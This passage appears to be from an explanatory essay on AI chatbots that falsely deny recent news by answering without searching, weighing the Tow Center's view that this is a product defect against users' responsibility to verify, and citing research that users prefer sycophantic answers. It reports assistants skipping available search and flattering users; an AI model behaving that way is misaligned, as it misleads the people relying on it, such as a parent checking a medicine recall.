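WIRED advised users to remember that AI platforms are "likely to be stuck in the past". In CJR, the Tow Center objects that this makes users responsible for something they can't see or control, since they don't know when a product will answer without searching. It also cites OpenAI's marketing claim that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask" and Perplexity's promise of real-time content from the web. The Tow Center argues that failing to use such a feature for a simple question about current events is a product defect.

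The argument is strong for the Maduro answers because the question was clear, the news was widely reported, and the search tool existed. OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will choose when to search, so a user who left that choice to it was using the product as advertised. A company can fix the fault once for everybody, while each user has to learn about it separately.

Batista and Griffiths' analysis also supports this view. Their imaginary user reasons perfectly and still goes wrong because she doesn't know how the chatbot selects its examples. Telling her to think harder wouldn't help, but the developer could change the selection method or explain it to her.

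Users still have reason to be careful, because no developer can prevent every false denial and an assistant often has no information about what depends on its answer. If an assistant is nearly always right, someone settling a bet about a sitcom has no good reason to check its answer, but a parent who asks whether her child's medicine has been recalled knows that a mistake could be serious and has good reason to check the manufacturer's website.

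Users' choices also influence what companies build. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again. Companies might therefore be reluctant to make their assistants slower, more hesitant and less agreeable, because they could lose customers to competitors that didn't. But users aren't responsible for a missing search that they had no way to detect.

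A user who doubts a denial can ask the assistant to search, request dated sources and phrase the question without revealing which answer she expects. These steps follow from the research on sources and sycophancy, although nobody seems to have tested them on false denials. The first two also depend on the provider offering search and showing the dates of sources.
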